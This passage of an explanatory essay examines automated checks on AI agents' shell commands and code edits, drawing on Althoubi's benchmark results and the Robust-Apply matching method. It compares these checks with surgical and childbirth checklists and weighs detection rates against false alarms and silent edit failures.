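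Every command goes through three checks. The shell's parser tests the syntax, a second check looks for the named program on the computer, and a third compares the command's options with those in the program's help text. The table shows the results for four commands, assuming the third check failed to extract `--colour` from the help text.

| Command | Syntax | Program | Options | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
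| `grep -rn "pat` | Unclosed quotation mark | – | – | Blocked |
| `grpe -rn pat` | Passes | Does not exist | – | Blocked |
| `grep -rn --colour pat` | Passes | Exists | `--colour` not found | Warning, although the command is valid |
| `rm -r old_reports` | Passes | Exists | Passes | Runs |

The third command searches files for "pat" and highlights the matches. Althoubi uses it to argue that a check should abstain when it is unsure, which would let the command through. But the version in the experiment abstains only on options with a single dash and several letters, such as `-rn`. It would still flag `--colour`, so Althoubi's recommended setup warns about such options without blocking the command.

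The syntax and program checks caught every error of their kind, which made up half of all the invalid commands, and raised no false alarms. The benchmark's design partly guarantees these perfect scores, because Althoubi used the same two tests to confirm that the commands were invalid. In practice the checks can be wrong. For example, the program check does not recognize shortcuts that a user has defined in the shell.

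The options check caught 91.6 per cent of invalid options. It missed some because it lets a command through when it cannot extract any options from the help text, which happened with about 9 per cent of programs. It also caused all the false alarms. Together, the three checks caught 95.8 per cent of invalid commands and flagged 10.0 per cent of valid ones, or 7.0 per cent when the options check abstained on the ambiguous form.

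Checks that flag even 7 per cent of valid commands could raise too many false alarms. Four out of five commands in the benchmark are invalid, but all 42 commands that Althoubi collected from a Claude model were valid. Suppose an agent writes 1,000 commands and 10 are invalid. The checks would flag about 10 invalid commands and 69 valid ones, so 88 per cent of the flags would be wrong. An operator who sees mostly false warnings may start to ignore them.

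Many of the mistakes that these checks catch would produce an error message anyway, as a misspelled program name usually does, and agents notice most error messages. In these cases, the check mainly saves the agent a failed attempt.

### Code edits and quiet failures

The checks help more with code edits, where mistakes often produce no error message. Suppose an agent reads a file and decides to replace lines 40 to 52. Before it acts, someone adds a line near the top. The edit then overwrites the wrong lines, but the program reports success.

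Althoubi's benchmark has 640 edits to 224 Python files. Althoubi wrote the correct final version of each file, then expressed the edit in several formats and changed the file's indentation or moved its lines. The table shows the outcomes after these changes as percentages of trials.

| How the edit identifies its place | Correct result | Silent failure |
|---|---|---|
| By quoting the old text exactly | 17.6 | 0.0 |
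| By quoting it, ignoring differences in spacing | 57.1 | 0.0 |
| By finding the most similar text | 97.7 | 2.3 |
| By line number | 0.0 | 99.1 |

If an edit quotes the text it is meant to replace, the program can compare the quotation with the current file and refuse the edit if they differ. It can't do this with a line number alone, which contains no information about what the line should say. Silent failures also depend on how the program handles multiple matches. For exact quotations, they rose from zero to 2.0 per cent when the program took the first match.

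Althoubi's own method, Robust-Apply, refuses quotations that are too short and looks for a unique match. If there is none, it gives each similar passage a score from 0 to 1 and accepts the best only if

*s*₁ ≥ 0.90 and *s*₁ − *s*₂ ≥ 0.20

where *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the two highest scores. The second condition prevents it from choosing between two nearly identical passages. It made one silent error in 8,320 trials, but it completed only 51 per cent of the altered single edits, compared with 98 per cent for the method that always looks for similar text. The refusals cost time, since the agent has to read the file again and write a new edit, but the file is undamaged.

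Althoubi introduced all the errors artificially and did not run agents on whole tasks with these checks in place. The results therefore show which mistakes the checks can stop, but not how often agents make those mistakes or how many more tasks agents would complete with the checks.

### Which items help

The idea that a checklist helps when an item forces someone to look may explain only some of these results. It fits the code edits well, because quoting the old text forces a comparison with the current file. It also fits the antibiotics at hospital 5, if the item made teams notice that nobody had given them. It doesn't readily explain why complications also fell at hospital 1, where the measured steps hardly changed.

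More checking doesn't guarantee better outcomes either. *The World Health Organization Safe Childbirth Checklist on Essential Birth Practices*, a meta-analysis of data from India, Indonesia and Pakistan, found that a childbirth checklist raised the use of recommended practices by 24 percentage points. It detected no difference in deaths in the full sample, although stillbirths were less common where observers saw staff use the checklist. An item that forces an observation helps only if the observation can reveal a problem the team can fix.

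An agent's checks don't always have to be automated. ACCORD's instructions told the agent to read a file before processing it, and this wording alone raised scores considerably. It may have worked better than Kraishan's line because it named what to read, while Kraishan's line left the agent to decide what a check involved. The two studies used different tasks and models, so this explanation needs a direct test. The test could give three groups of agents the same tasks, with Kraishan's general line for the first group, an instruction to query important values again for the second, and a program that repeats the query automatically for the third. If the second and third groups did equally well, a specific instruction would be enough.

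A checklist also seems to catch only the problems its author foresaw. The command `rm -r old_reports` passes all three of Althoubi's checks even if a backup job reads the folder every night, because none of them tests for such a job. Althoubi also proposes checking that a path exists before a file operation. If the destination folder was missing, this check would have stopped Gemini CLI from moving files there, but someone has to think of each such check and write it.

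The surgical checklist partly avoids this limit by including open questions. One is whether the anaesthetist has any concerns about this particular patient, and the answer can be a danger that nobody considered when writing the list. In South Carolina, hospitals whose staff reported larger improvements in teamwork had larger reductions in deaths, though this correlation doesn't show that the checklist conversations caused the reductions.

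An agent can also use an open question, as it does in conjecture and refutation. But the surgeon, the nurse and the anaesthetist each know something about the patient that the others may not. A second model that reads the agent's history has no such information to add unless it can also inspect the server.
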